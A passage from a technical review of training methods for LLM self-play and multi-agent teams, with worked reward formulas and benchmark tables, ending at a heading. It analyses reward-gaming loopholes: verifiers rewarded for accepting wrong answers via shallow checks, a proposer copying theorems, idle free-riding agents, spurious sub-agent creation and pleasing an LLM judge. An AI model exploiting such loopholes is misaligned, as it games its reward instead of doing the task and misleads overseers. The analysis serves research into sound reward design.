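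Without the tool reward, the average was only 48.7, and Xia and colleagues conclude that rewarding tool use is necessary. But 48.7 is lower than the untrained model's score with Python, so this version of the training made the model worse. R-Zero, a similar method with no tools and no tool reward, reached 54.7 in the same comparison. Removing the tool reward should reduce the gain from training, but it is hard to see why it would cause a loss, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

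### Many tools and two sets of weights

An agent that books flights or manages a calendar has to choose among many tools and fill in their arguments correctly. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this. The proposer, which they call the generator, writes a user's request, a list of tools with their parameters, and the correct call. Its prompt specifies the domain and the number of tools and calls, which keeps the tasks varied. The solver sees the request and the list and writes its own call. The tools don't need to work, because training only compares the solver's call with the generator's.

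The generator earns reward for well-formed output and for consistency, which requires that the tool is available, the call includes every required argument, and the argument values appear in the request. It also earns a reward for difficulty, which is highest when between 25% and 75% of eight attempts succeed. The solver also rates the task's coherence from 1 to 5.

For accuracy, the solver earns 0.2 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right argument names and 0.5 for the right values. If it picks the right tool and both argument names but gets one of the two values wrong, it earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75. An extra call divides that score by 1.25, leaving 0.6. The solver gets separate credit for correct formatting.

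Training with Tool-R0 raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average over five tool-calling benchmarks from 24.85 to a reported 47.84. The same model trained on existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples averaged between 43.6 and 46.1. Tool-R0's lead over the best dataset is smaller than reported, because its five published scores average 47.3. Larger models gained much less, with Qwen2.5-3B improving by 4.5 points and Llama 3.2 3B by 4.4.

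When the 1.5-billion-parameter model used one set of weights for both roles, it scored only 30.42. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting updates, since the generator has to explore many kinds of task while the solver has to be exact. They call separate weights essential for such open-ended tasks. But *Absolute Zero* used one set of weights for both roles, and its models improved substantially. Its models were larger, its tasks were narrower, and it compared rewards only within the same role, any of which might have reduced the conflict. The evidence supports separate weights for small models learning varied tool calls, but not for proposer–solver training in general.

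### A third player that writes the checks

Python can check a program's output, but neither a majority vote nor the generator's own answer is an independent check. In *UnifiedPlayers*, Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026) train a planner to set mathematics questions, an executor to attempt them with Python, and an evaluator to write the checks, which are small programs called verifiers that accept or reject an attempt. All three start from the same base model but have separate weights.

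For each question, the executor makes eight attempts and the evaluator writes four verifiers. A fixed program then makes five altered copies of every attempt. It changes a number in the code and reruns it, deletes a reasoning step, swaps two neighbouring steps, cuts the attempt short and adds a wrong answer, or mislabels the programming language. Each verifier therefore judges 8 originals and 40 altered copies. The verdicts form a table with one row for each working verifier and one column for each original or copy. Here is an invented example, with each row reduced to totals:

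| Verifier | Originals accepted | Altered copies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 8 | 32 of 40 |
| B | 6 of 8 | 24 of 40 |
| C | 8 of 8 | 16 of 40 |
| D | Code does not compile | Code does not compile |

All three rewards draw on this table. The planner earns

r_planner = U + V − 0.5R

U is the uncertainty of the executor's answers, min(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that give the majority answer. If 5 of 8 attempts give that answer, U = min(0.625, 0.375) = 0.375. V measures how well the evaluator can write checks for the question. It is the sum of the working verifiers' rejection rates for altered copies, divided by the number of verifiers requested. If four are requested and three work, with rejection rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, V = (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.45. R measures repetition of earlier questions. If R is 0.2, the planner's reward is 0.375 + 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.725.

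The executor's reward for an attempt is the share of working verifiers that accept it:

r_executor = (verifiers that accept the attempt) / (working verifiers)

An attempt that B and C accept and A rejects earns 2/3. Unlike in Agent0, agreement with the other attempts earns nothing by itself. The evaluator's reward for each verifier is

r_evaluator = 0.4 × (share of originals accepted) + 0.5 × (share of altered copies rejected) − 0.1 × (redundancy)

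Redundancy is the similarity between a verifier's code and that of the most similar other verifier. If A's redundancy is 0.3, its total is 0.25 + 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.62. The second term is zero for a verifier that accepts everything, and the first is zero for one that rejects everything.

Each player's learning changes the data and rewards of the others, so Liao and colleagues train one player at a time. In each of three rounds, they update the planner 200 times, then the executor 300 times, then the evaluator 200 times. The executor practises on the updated planner's questions, and the evaluator then judges the updated executor's attempts. The updated evaluator does not affect the other two until the next round. The players cooperate in the sense that they learn from the same evidence, but they do not share a reward.

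With Qwen3-4B, UnifiedPlayers averaged 56.4 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.7 for Agent0 and 44.0 for the untrained model with Python. On five benchmarks in other areas it averaged 46.1, compared with Agent0's 42.1. Liao and colleagues ran Agent0 themselves, and their own system used 35% more computing time on graphics processors (GPUs). They also varied which players learned, while the frozen players went on producing questions and verifiers:

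| Players that learned | Mathematics | Other areas | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 50.6 | 40.5 | 312 |
| Planner and executor | 52.9 | 42.3 | 360 |
| Executor and evaluator | 53.7 | 43.3 | 384 |
| All three | 56.4 | 46.1 | 432 |
| All three, with delayed feedback | 54.9 | 44.4 | 432 |

Training the executor alone produced more than half of the 12.4-point gain in mathematics. On average, training the planner added 2.5 points and training the evaluator added 3.3. These two effects are nearly additive in mathematics, so there is little sign there that training one player increased the benefit of training the other. The last row shows a version in which all players learned from questions, attempts and verifiers produced at the start of the round. With equal computing time, that version scored 1.5 points lower in mathematics, which is good evidence for the alternating schedule.

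Other comparisons changed the feedback. The mathematics average fell to 51.6 without the altered copies. It was 54.3 with one verifier per question, and 54.2 without V or without the redundancy penalty.

### Does the evaluator learn to recognise right answers?

The evaluator earns reward for accepting the executor's own attempts, right or wrong. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these accepted attempts may contain errors. Their reward weights can be used to calculate when accepting a wrong attempt increases the evaluator's reward.

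Accepting one of the eight originals adds 0.4/8 = 0.05 to a verifier's reward, and rejecting one of the 40 copies adds 0.5/40 = 0.0125. If an attempt has a wrong answer, a perfect verifier rejects it and all five of its copies, which earns 5 × 0.0125 = 0.0625. A verifier that wrongly accepts the attempt earns 0.05 plus 0.0125 for each copy it rejects, so it earns more than the perfect verifier if it rejects at least two of the five copies.

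This is easy to do without checking the mathematics. One of the published example checks compares only the code's last output with the final answer. If the task is to count the divisors of 196, an attempt might print 8 and answer 8, and this check would accept it although the right answer is 9. The check would still usually reject two of the copies, the one whose changed code prints something else and the one with an inserted answer. It would therefore earn 0.075 from this attempt, compared with 0.0625 for a perfect verifier.

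The redundancy penalty offers some protection by deducting up to 0.1 from a verifier that duplicates another, enough to cancel this advantage even if all eight attempts are wrong. But the penalty compares source code, so the same shallow check written differently could escape it. The altered copies also cause the opposite problem, because swapping two independent reasoning steps can leave a solution correct, and the evaluator still earns reward for rejecting it.

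The reported verifier accuracy of 84.2% measures how well verifiers distinguish originals from altered copies, so accepting a wrong original counts as a success. The figure therefore doesn't show how often verifiers accept wrong attempts. A direct test would apply them to attempts at problems with known answers and count the wrong ones they accept. The indirect evidence is better, since training the evaluator raised the executor's scores on independent benchmarks, which would be unlikely if the verifiers mostly rewarded mistakes.

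### Partial credit for long tasks

Some tasks make lasting changes, such as paying a bill in one app and recording it in another. The proposer often can't tell at the start which of these tasks are possible, and a solver that fails at the last step looks no better than one that did nothing. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem with the safeguard from the robot-arm experiment, in which Alice had to reach a goal before she could set it. The proposer explores the environment, declares a task and carries it out. The system saves a snapshot of the environment whenever the proposer declares a subtask complete, and another at the end.

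The solver starts from the same state and sees only the task description. It earns a reward of 1 if its final state matches the proposer's, and otherwise the share of subtasks whose saved states it reached. Suppose a task has three subtasks and four failed attempts complete 0, 1, 1 and 2 of them. With a reward only for full success, all four would earn 0 and would give GRPO no training signal. With partial credit they earn 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, about 22% of attempts earned nothing by the end of training, compared with 39% without subtask rewards.

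The formula gives an attempt 1 for reaching every saved subtask, even if the attempt ends in the wrong state. For example, if making a payment is the only subtask, a solver that makes the payment and then cancels it still earns 1.

Success rates, in per cent, were as follows. ALFWorld is a text-based household, ScienceWorld is a text-based science laboratory, and the AppWorld figures are for a 30-billion-parameter model:

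| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Best other self-play method tested | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

The last row involves more training than the one above it, so the comparison does not prove that self-play is a better use of the extra steps. When the proposer wrote tasks without exploring and the solver's most common final state served as the answer, ScienceWorld success was 4.8%, worse than with no training. Adding exploration raised it to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it further to 42.9%. Liu and colleagues note that subtasks changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. In AppWorld, the benefit was concentrated in the most complex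 tasks, where partial credit should help most.

### Which tasks are worth setting?

All these proposers earn a reward for difficulty, but the formulas disagree about the best level. The table applies them to a task on which the solver makes eight attempts:

| Difficulty reward | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
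| Agent0 and Explorer-Zero | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tool-R0 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| UnifiedPlayers | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

*Absolute Zero* describes tasks of moderate difficulty as the most rewarded, but its formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never gets right. The systems also count successes differently. Absolute Zero counts correct answers, Explorer-Zero counts attempts that end in a final state the proposer reached, and Tool-R0 counts calls that match the generator's. Agent0 and UnifiedPlayers count only how many attempts agree, so "1 of 8" means that all eight answers differ. A badly written question can produce that result as easily as a hard one.

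Two tasks can be equally difficult and still teach different things. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore records the solver's recurring mistakes and steers the proposer towards them. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with one based on the estimated direction in which training on a task would change the solver. The gradient for a solved problem indicates how training on that problem would change each of the model's weights. *CompassPlay* computes this gradient for the proposed task and for a set of reference problems that represent the skill the designers want. The proposer's reward is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, the measure El Kandoussi used to compare agents' profiles.

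A positive value means that a small training step on the task should also improve performance on the reference problems, and a negative value means that it should make performance worse. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients, so a task can't score well just because its gradient is large. Tasks are still filtered by difficulty, because the reward applies only to those that the solver solves in some attempts but not all.

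In coding self-play with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method used 32 mathematics problems with solutions as its reference set, so it uses some outside data. It averaged 58.4 on coding and 50.4 on mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 for the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero*. The 2.7-point gain in mathematics is uncertain because results varied by about that much across the three training runs.

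*CompassPlay* also tried the method on theorem proving, where the proposer saw an already proved theorem and the reference gradient came from its proof. The proposer learned to copy the theorem, and 96% of its eligible proposals were nearly identical to it by iteration 75. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. With this change, the method matched the difficulty reward's final result using 40% fewer GPU-hours, though each was run only once.

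Studies differ on how much rewarding the proposer helps. In the *CompassPlay* coding experiment, a single run trained with only the solver's reward reached 55.0 on coding and 48.0 on mathematics, about two points lower on coding than with the difficulty reward and no lower on mathematics. In Tool-R0, the solver gained 16.8 points when the generator was never trained, compared with 23 when it was. In Agent0, however, training with an untrained proposer left the solver at 46.8, below its starting score. In most of these experiments, the solver improved more from practice on self-generated tasks than from the proposer learning which tasks to generate.

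### Was the tool use emergent or paid for?

| System | Tools the solver can call | Instruction to use them | Reward for using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | None | None | None |
| Agent0 | Python | Prompt asks for programs | Proposer earns more when the solver makes more calls, up to four |
| Tool-R0 | Any on the menu | Prompt asks for tool calls | Solver earns reward for the correct call |
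| UnifiedPlayers | Python | Prompt offers Python "when helpful" | No term counts calls |
| Explorer-Zero | Commands or apps | The environment requires them | Solver must repeat a particular call for some subtasks; proposer earns reward for varied actions |
| *CompassPlay* | None | None | None |

Tool use in Tool-R0 is not emergent, because the solver is rewarded for making the correct call. Agent0 instead rewards the proposer for tool calls. Its solver is rewarded only for its answer, so an extra call helps it only if the call leads to the majority answer. But the rise from 1.65 to 2.60 calls per task comes from tasks that the proposer learned to write to provoke calls. To find out whether the solver itself became more likely to use Python, Xia and colleagues would have to count its calls on a fixed set of questions before and after training.

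Explorer-Zero is a mixed case. The solver has to act on the environment to do anything, but most of its reward depends on the states it reaches, so its choice of actions is largely not directly rewarded. The proposer went from using about 0.8 subtasks per task to 2.3, but this is not emergent because each subtask earned a bonus. The proposer also halved the number of turns it spent exploring, from 14 to 7. No reward term directly rewarded this, although the subtask bonus may have encouraged it to start work sooner.

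UnifiedPlayers has the best claim to emergent tool use, since its prompt lets the executor choose whether to use tools and its designers attached no reward or penalty to tool calls. However, Liao and colleagues report higher scores, not more frequent or better-chosen calls. The evaluator may also have rewarded tool use indirectly. The example verifier that compares the code's output with the final answer rejects any attempt without code output, even a correct one. If the evaluator writes many checks like this, the executor gets more reward when it runs Python.

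## How is a team with different roles and tools trained on one reward?

The simplest way to train a team is to score its joint result and update every agent with that score. *LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does this with MAGRPO, a team version of GRPO. Later methods keep the team score but change which outputs they compare, or add a reward for each agent's own work.

### One score for everyone

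MAGRPO compares G attempts by the whole team. The advantage of attempt g is its reward minus the group's average:

Â⁽ᵍ⁾ = R⁽ᵍ⁾ − mean(R)

When a task has several turns, R is the sum of the rewards from the current turn to the last. MAGRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its clipping and its penalty for drifting from a reference model. Amato identifies the update as the older decentralised policy gradient of Peshkin and colleagues, with a group average as the baseline.

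In the coding experiment, two models with 3 billion parameters each wrote part of a Python program without seeing the other's output. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote a main function that could call it. The reward checked that both functions were present, then the syntax, then the share of tests passed. It added a bonus if the main function made proper use of the helper. The researchers used HumanEval, a standard set of problems, and CoopHumanEval, a set they assembled from problems that two programmers could sensibly divide. These are the percentages of tests passed:

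| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Two 3B models, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two 3B models, trained, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3B models, trained, several turns with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |
| One 7B model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 |

The fairest comparison is between the pair trained for one turn and the trained single model, because neither received error reports. The pair did better on problems that are easy to divide and worse on HumanEval, where some problems are too small to divide.

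On CoopHumanEval, the score for using the helper rose from 24.0 to 83.7, but the bonus directly rewarded using it. Sometimes the helper did the core work and the main function added a backup. In other cases, the main function split up the problem and gave the helper one part. These ways of dividing the work are more plausibly emergent, because the reward favoured neither.

### What an idle agent learns

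Suppose a searcher looks up facts and a programmer uses them to compute an answer. In one of four attempts, the searcher sends an empty message, but the programmer can supply the fact itself.

| Attempt | Searcher | Programmer | Team reward | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches | Right | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Idles | Right | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Searches | Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Searches | Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

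Idling gets +0.5. Searching gets +0.5 once and −0.5 twice, for a total of −0.5. The update therefore pushes the searcher towards idling, even though the searcher did its job in attempts 3 and 4 and the programmer made the mistakes.

More data can correct this error because it comes from chance. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li et al., 2025) derives the shared update from the gradient of the expected team reward, so the update points in the right direction on average. If searching helps, it will eventually have a higher average advantage than idling, but this can take many attempts. Suppose the team succeeds in 60% of attempts when the searcher works and 50% when it idles. The difference is 0.1, while the reward of a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The team would need about 200 attempts of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard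 error. Every additional agent adds its own variation to the team's score and makes the difference harder to detect.

More data does not help if the programmer no longer needs the searcher. Searching and idling then earn the same team reward on average, so the reward gives the searcher no incentive to search. To find out whether trained teams free-ride like this, researchers have to measure each agent's contribution.

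### Comparing answers to the same prompt

GRPO compares answers fairly when they all respond to the same prompt. In a team, the prompts match only on the first turn. By the second turn, a programmer's prompt includes its first program and its partner's tests, which differ between attempts. A good revision of a badly flawed program can score lower than a careless revision of a nearly correct one. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points to the same problem with using ordinary GRPO for teams.

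Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, propose AT-GRPO, which compares outputs only if they come from the same agent at the same turn. It works as follows:

1. The agent whose turn it is writes several candidate responses to one prompt. The experiments used four.
2. The environment scores each candidate, and the advantages come from comparing these four scores.
3. The best candidate becomes part of the history, and the next agent writes its candidates from there.
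4. When the rollout ends, each agent's candidates and advantages update the weights it uses.

With two agents and four turns, this takes 32 responses, as many as four complete rollouts would. But training follows only one path, in which each agent continues from its partner's best candidate, so agents probably get little practice recovering from a partner's bad work. Each candidate is also scored immediately, so the score can leave out the value of a message that helps later.

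AT-GRPO adds a local reward to the team's:

rᵢ = α · r_team + r_local,i

The experiments set α to 1. For a programmer and a tester, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The programmer's local reward is also its program's pass rate. The tester's local reward is the pass rate of a known correct solution on the tests it wrote. This gives the tester a reason not to idle, but it would also give the full local reward for tests so easy that any program passes them. Only the team reward encourages the tester to write tests that find faults.

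### Does the trained team beat a trained single agent?

Zhao and colleagues trained teams on puzzles, route planning, programming and mathematics. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Plan-Path is about finding a route across a grid. LiveCodeBench and CodeContests are sets of programming problems, and AIME25 is a mathematics competition. With Qwen3-8B, the success rates in per cent were:

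| System | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 9.0 | 12.0 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 14.0 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 26.7 |
| Team, untrained | 16.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 30.0 |
| Team, ordinary GRPO | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 10.3 | 26.7 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 96.0 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 35.2 |
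| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 98.0 | 96.0 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 40.0 |

The jump from 14% to 98% on Sokoban is between a single agent and a team, which differ in several ways. On the planning tasks, the single agent only chooses actions, while the team has one agent that uses tools and another that checks the results and acts. Even without training, the team beats the trained single agent on all five tasks, so part of its advantage comes from the tools and the workflow.

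Ordinary GRPO raised the untrained team's scores on the planning tasks but lowered them on the other three. AT-GRPO raised them on all five, though by only half a point on CodeContests.

Another experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, is better evidence that training together matters. Zhao and colleagues found that the two Plan-Path agents solved 16% of the tasks when trained separately and then combined, but about 96% when trained together using AT-GRPO and separate weights. A team trained together with ordinary GRPO already reached 82%, so most of the gain did not depend on AT-GRPO's more careful comparisons.

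In the transcripts, the tool user learned to write standard route-finding algorithms, and its partner learned to interpret the output and correct the final list of moves. Zhao and colleagues call this emergent collaboration. The designers assigned the roles, and the model probably knew the algorithms from pretraining, but it seems to have learned to use them here during training. When the researchers swapped the two agents' weights, success fell from 96% to 6%. This shows that the weights had specialised, as expected when each set had practised only one role. It is weaker evidence that the agents had adapted to each other.

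The benefit of adding more agents was less clear. In a different design, with several reasoners and tool users and one judge, accuracy on AIME24 rose from 18.2% to 47.7% as the team grew to seven agents. But the two-agent teams trained with AT-GRPO scored between 50% and 57% on the same competition.

### Agents that act at different rates

The number of times an agent acts can also vary between attempts. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search team in which a verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, then calls a search agent if it does and an answer agent if it doesn't. The search agent may act often in attempts that are going badly and not at all in those that are going well.

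Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the search agent searches 0, 0, 1 and 3 times in them, respectively. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Under ordinary GRPO, the one search in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.58, and the three searches in the failed attempt get −1.73 each. The average across the four searches is −1.15, so training discourages most of what the search agent did, even if its searches could not have been better.

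Dr. MAS computes a separate mean and standard deviation over each agent's own actions. The search agent's four actions have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The advantages become +1.73 and three times −0.58, which average zero. This also keeps the updates to a reasonable size. Feng and colleagues show that ordinary GRPO multiplies the expected squared size of agent k's update by about

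(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the team's mean and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ are the agent's own. In the example, this factor is 2.33. With Dr. MAS it is always 1.

The following scores are average accuracies over 16 attempts per question. The mathematics team had a solver and a verifier.

| Model and task | Single agent, GRPO | Shared weights: GRPO / Dr. MAS | Separate weights: GRPO / Dr. MAS |
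|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 55.9 | 56.8 / 59.0 | 57.5 / 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 56.6 | 57.8 / 62.3 | 58.1 / 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, search | 32.5 | 34.8 / 36.7 | 34.5 / 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 42.1 | 41.5 / 42.5 | 28.0 / 43.8 |

The team that scored 28.0 learned under the shared reward to stop calling its search agent, although search was useful. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the oversized updates. When they gave each agent its own standard deviation but kept the common mean, accuracy recovered to 42.9, so the scale of the updates seems to have mattered more than the common mean.

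That one failure also accounts for most of the 15% relative improvement over GRPO that Feng and colleagues report on search. Without the failed configuration, the improvement is about 5%. The Dr. MAS teams gained between 0.4 and 5.7 points over a trained single agent, much less than AT-GRPO's gains on planning tasks.

### A main agent and its tool users

The next two methods are for research tasks in which a main agent plans and delegates searches. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-GRPO, which trains a main agent and a sub-agent with separate weights. The main agent has a reasoning tool, and the sub-agent can search the web and open pages. M-GRPO calculates each agent's advantage by comparing its rewards only with other rewards for the same role.

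The main agent's reward is 0.1 for a valid format plus 0.9 for a correct answer. The sub-agent earns

R_sub = 0.1 · format + 0.4 · (main agent's answer is correct) + 0.5 · judge

where "judge" is a language model's score for the sub-agent's own work. An invalid format earns nothing. If the judge's score runs from 0 to 1, a sub-agent that does nothing useful in a successful attempt earns 0.5, while one that does perfect work in a failed attempt earns 0.6. This reduces the reward for idling, but it also gives the sub-agent a reason to please the judge. Hong and colleagues consider the balance crucial. More weight on the team's result would punish the sub-agent for the main agent's mistakes, and more weight on the judge could reward work that doesn't help the team.

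The main agent may call the sub-agent once in one attempt and five times in another, but the training software works best with batches of a fixed size. M-GRPO therefore copies or drops sub-agent records at random until each attempt has eight, so if the main agent made only one call, that call counts eight times.

Hong and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen3-30B-A3B on difficult research questions. Training both the main agent and the sub-agent gave the highest reward, training only the main agent came second, and training a single agent came last. Training both also beat training only the main agent on three public benchmarks. The single agent had all the sub-agent's tools, which makes this a better comparison than AT-GRPO's. But the two-agent team used 64 GPUs and had two sets of weights to train, while the single agent used 32 GPUs and had one.

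MATPO (Mo et al.) uses the same model weights for planner and worker, and only the prompt sets the role. The planner's final answer is easy to check, but a worker's subtask usually has no known answer, so MATPO gives every worker in an attempt the same advantage as the planner. An idle worker in a successful attempt therefore gets full credit, as in MAGRPO.

MATPO scored an average of 18.38% higher, in relative terms, than single-agent baselines on three research benchmarks. Extra weights can't explain this gain. Mo and colleagues argue for a team mainly because search results are long and full of irrelevant text. A worker reads them and returns a short answer, so the planner has less to read and fewer distractions. A team can therefore be useful even when its members have the same skills.

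The comparison with a single agent can also depend on when training stops. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) reports an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model in which, after 100 training steps, the team reached 68% accuracy and a single agent reached 60%. The team's solver reached only 56%, so the rest of the workflow added the other 12 points. After 180 steps, the solver had fallen to 34% and the team to 61%, while the single agent had risen to 64%.

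### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Game theory has a standard way to divide a team's result among its members. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the result, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join the team:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, v(S) is the result group S achieves, and the sum runs over all groups that don't include agent i. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley-based credit to train a planner and workers that share one set of weights.

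Suppose a searcher alone solves 20% of tasks, a programmer alone solves 40%, and the two together solve 90%. A reviewer is also on the team but never changes the result. Three agents can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Searcher adds | Programmer adds | Reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher before programmer (3 orders) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Programmer before searcher (3 orders) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
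| Average | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 |

The values add up to the team's 0.90, and the idle reviewer gets nothing. MAGRPO would have given the reviewer the same advantage as the other agents.

Three agents can form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and ten agents can form 1,024. Each group needs enough rollouts to estimate its success rate, which takes too much compute for a large team, so the designers have to rely on approximations. They also have to decide what replaces a removed agent's output. The team might receive an empty message or the output of an untrained model, and the two choices can give different values.

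Only two of the 84 works collected for *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* assign credit to individual messages, and only one of those two estimates what would have happened without the message.

### Training only the orchestrator

An orchestrator is a main agent that creates its own sub-agents and decides which ones work at the same time. The best-known trained orchestrator is Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI. According to the survey of orchestration traces, it can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 over 4,000 steps.

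Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2.5 describes handling the credit problem by training only the orchestrator and freezing the sub-agents' weights. The sub-agents become part of the environment, like a search engine, and the orchestrator gets all the credit or blame. But the sub-agents can't learn to work better with the orchestrator. In the M-GRPO experiments, training both agents worked better than training only the main one, which suggests that freezing the sub-agents can hurt performance.

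The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, measures how well the orchestrator completed the whole task. If this were the only reward, the orchestrator could fall into what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which it does all the work itself, one step after another, instead of delegating. This can happen because an orchestrator that is still bad at delegating may get better results alone. It then tries sub-agents less often and has less chance to learn how to use them. The first part, r_parallel, counters this by rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents.

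But the orchestrator can collect that reward by creating sub-agents that have nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second part, r_finish, therefore rewards completed subtasks. This should discourage the orchestrator from assigning subtasks that sub-agents are unlikely to finish, but trivial subtasks could still earn both bonuses. Moonshot also gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the task reward remains at the end of training.

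Creating sub-agents is not an emergent behaviour in Kimi K2.5, because the reward directly included a bonus for it. If the orchestrator gets better at deciding when to create them, and keeps improving after the bonuses end, that improvement is more plausibly emergent. Knowing when to stop is a separate skill, and as of May 2026 the survey found no method that explicitly trained it.

### Do more parallel agents save time?

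Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. They measured how many sub-agents were running at once, on average, whenever any were running. They also measured the time gained:

parallelism gain = (total time of all model and tool calls) / (actual duration of the task)

Suppose an orchestrator plans alone for 60 seconds and then has four sub-agents work in parallel for 15 seconds each. The speedup over running the sub-agents one after another is only (60 + 4 × 15) / 75 = 1.6, because planning takes 60 of the 75 seconds.

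Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues conclude that how an orchestrator arranges the work matters more than the number of agents. Their measure may overstate the time saved by wasteful teams, because it counts duplicated work as a saving. If two sub-agents do the same job at the same time, the total time of the calls doubles while the duration stays the same.

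Running more sub-agents did not ensure better answers either. Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8 over the eight tasks, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4. This doesn't show that Moonshot's training failed, because *SwarmBench* had Kimi direct other companies' models in an unfamiliar framework, and Kimi did comparatively well on tasks that depended on delegation.

Delegation can still outperform a single agent at the same cost. Gao and colleagues let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent revise its work until it had spent as much as a team led by the same model. On long-text generation, the single agent scored 31.3 and the team scored 40.5. The team also did better on two of the other three tasks in this comparison, but part of its lead may be because it could use several different models as sub-agents.

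### One set of weights or several?

Separate weights let each agent specialise, but they require more systems to generate rollouts. Mo and colleagues point out that a planner with K separately trained workers needs K + 1 systems, while a shared model needs one. Separately trained agents also learn only from their own attempts. With shared weights, every role's data helps train the same model, but an update that helps one role may harm another. Tool-R0's smallest model had this problem when it used one set of weights both to write tasks and to solve them.

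Zhao and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the task. Programming and testing require different skills, so separate weights should help. In their mathematics team, the tool user also has to reason and could learn from the reasoner's data, so sharing can be better. Averaged over three benchmarks in each area, their results with AT-GRPO were:

| Task and model | Shared weights | Separate weights |
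|---|---|---|
| Programming, 1.7B | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Programming, 8B | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| Mathematics, 1.7B | 24.3 | 22.3 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 47.3 | 51.2 |

The programming results fit the argument, but the mathematics results fit it only for the smaller model. Two of the three mathematics benchmarks are also competitions with only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with Dr. MAS, separate weights were better for the smaller mathematics model and shared weights for the larger one, the opposite of the pattern in AT-GRPO. The evidence doesn't yet support a rule about which tasks need separate weights.

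The practical case for separate weights is stronger, because they let a team combine models of different sizes. Feng and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter verifier but replaced the search and answer agents with 3-billion-parameter models. Accuracy stayed almost the same, while the cost of running the team fell by 42% and its response time by 32%. For agents that use the same base model, private adapters are a compromise that uses fewer resources.

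## What happens when a whole organisation of agents is trained together?

In most of the trained teams described so far, the designers fixed the number of agents and gave each one a role. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator creates its own sub-agents, but training leaves those sub-agents unchanged. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues at General Reasoning, 2026) dropped both restrictions by training a model to assemble a new team for each task and updating every member on the team's result, without trying to work out which member was responsible.

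### Hiring a team

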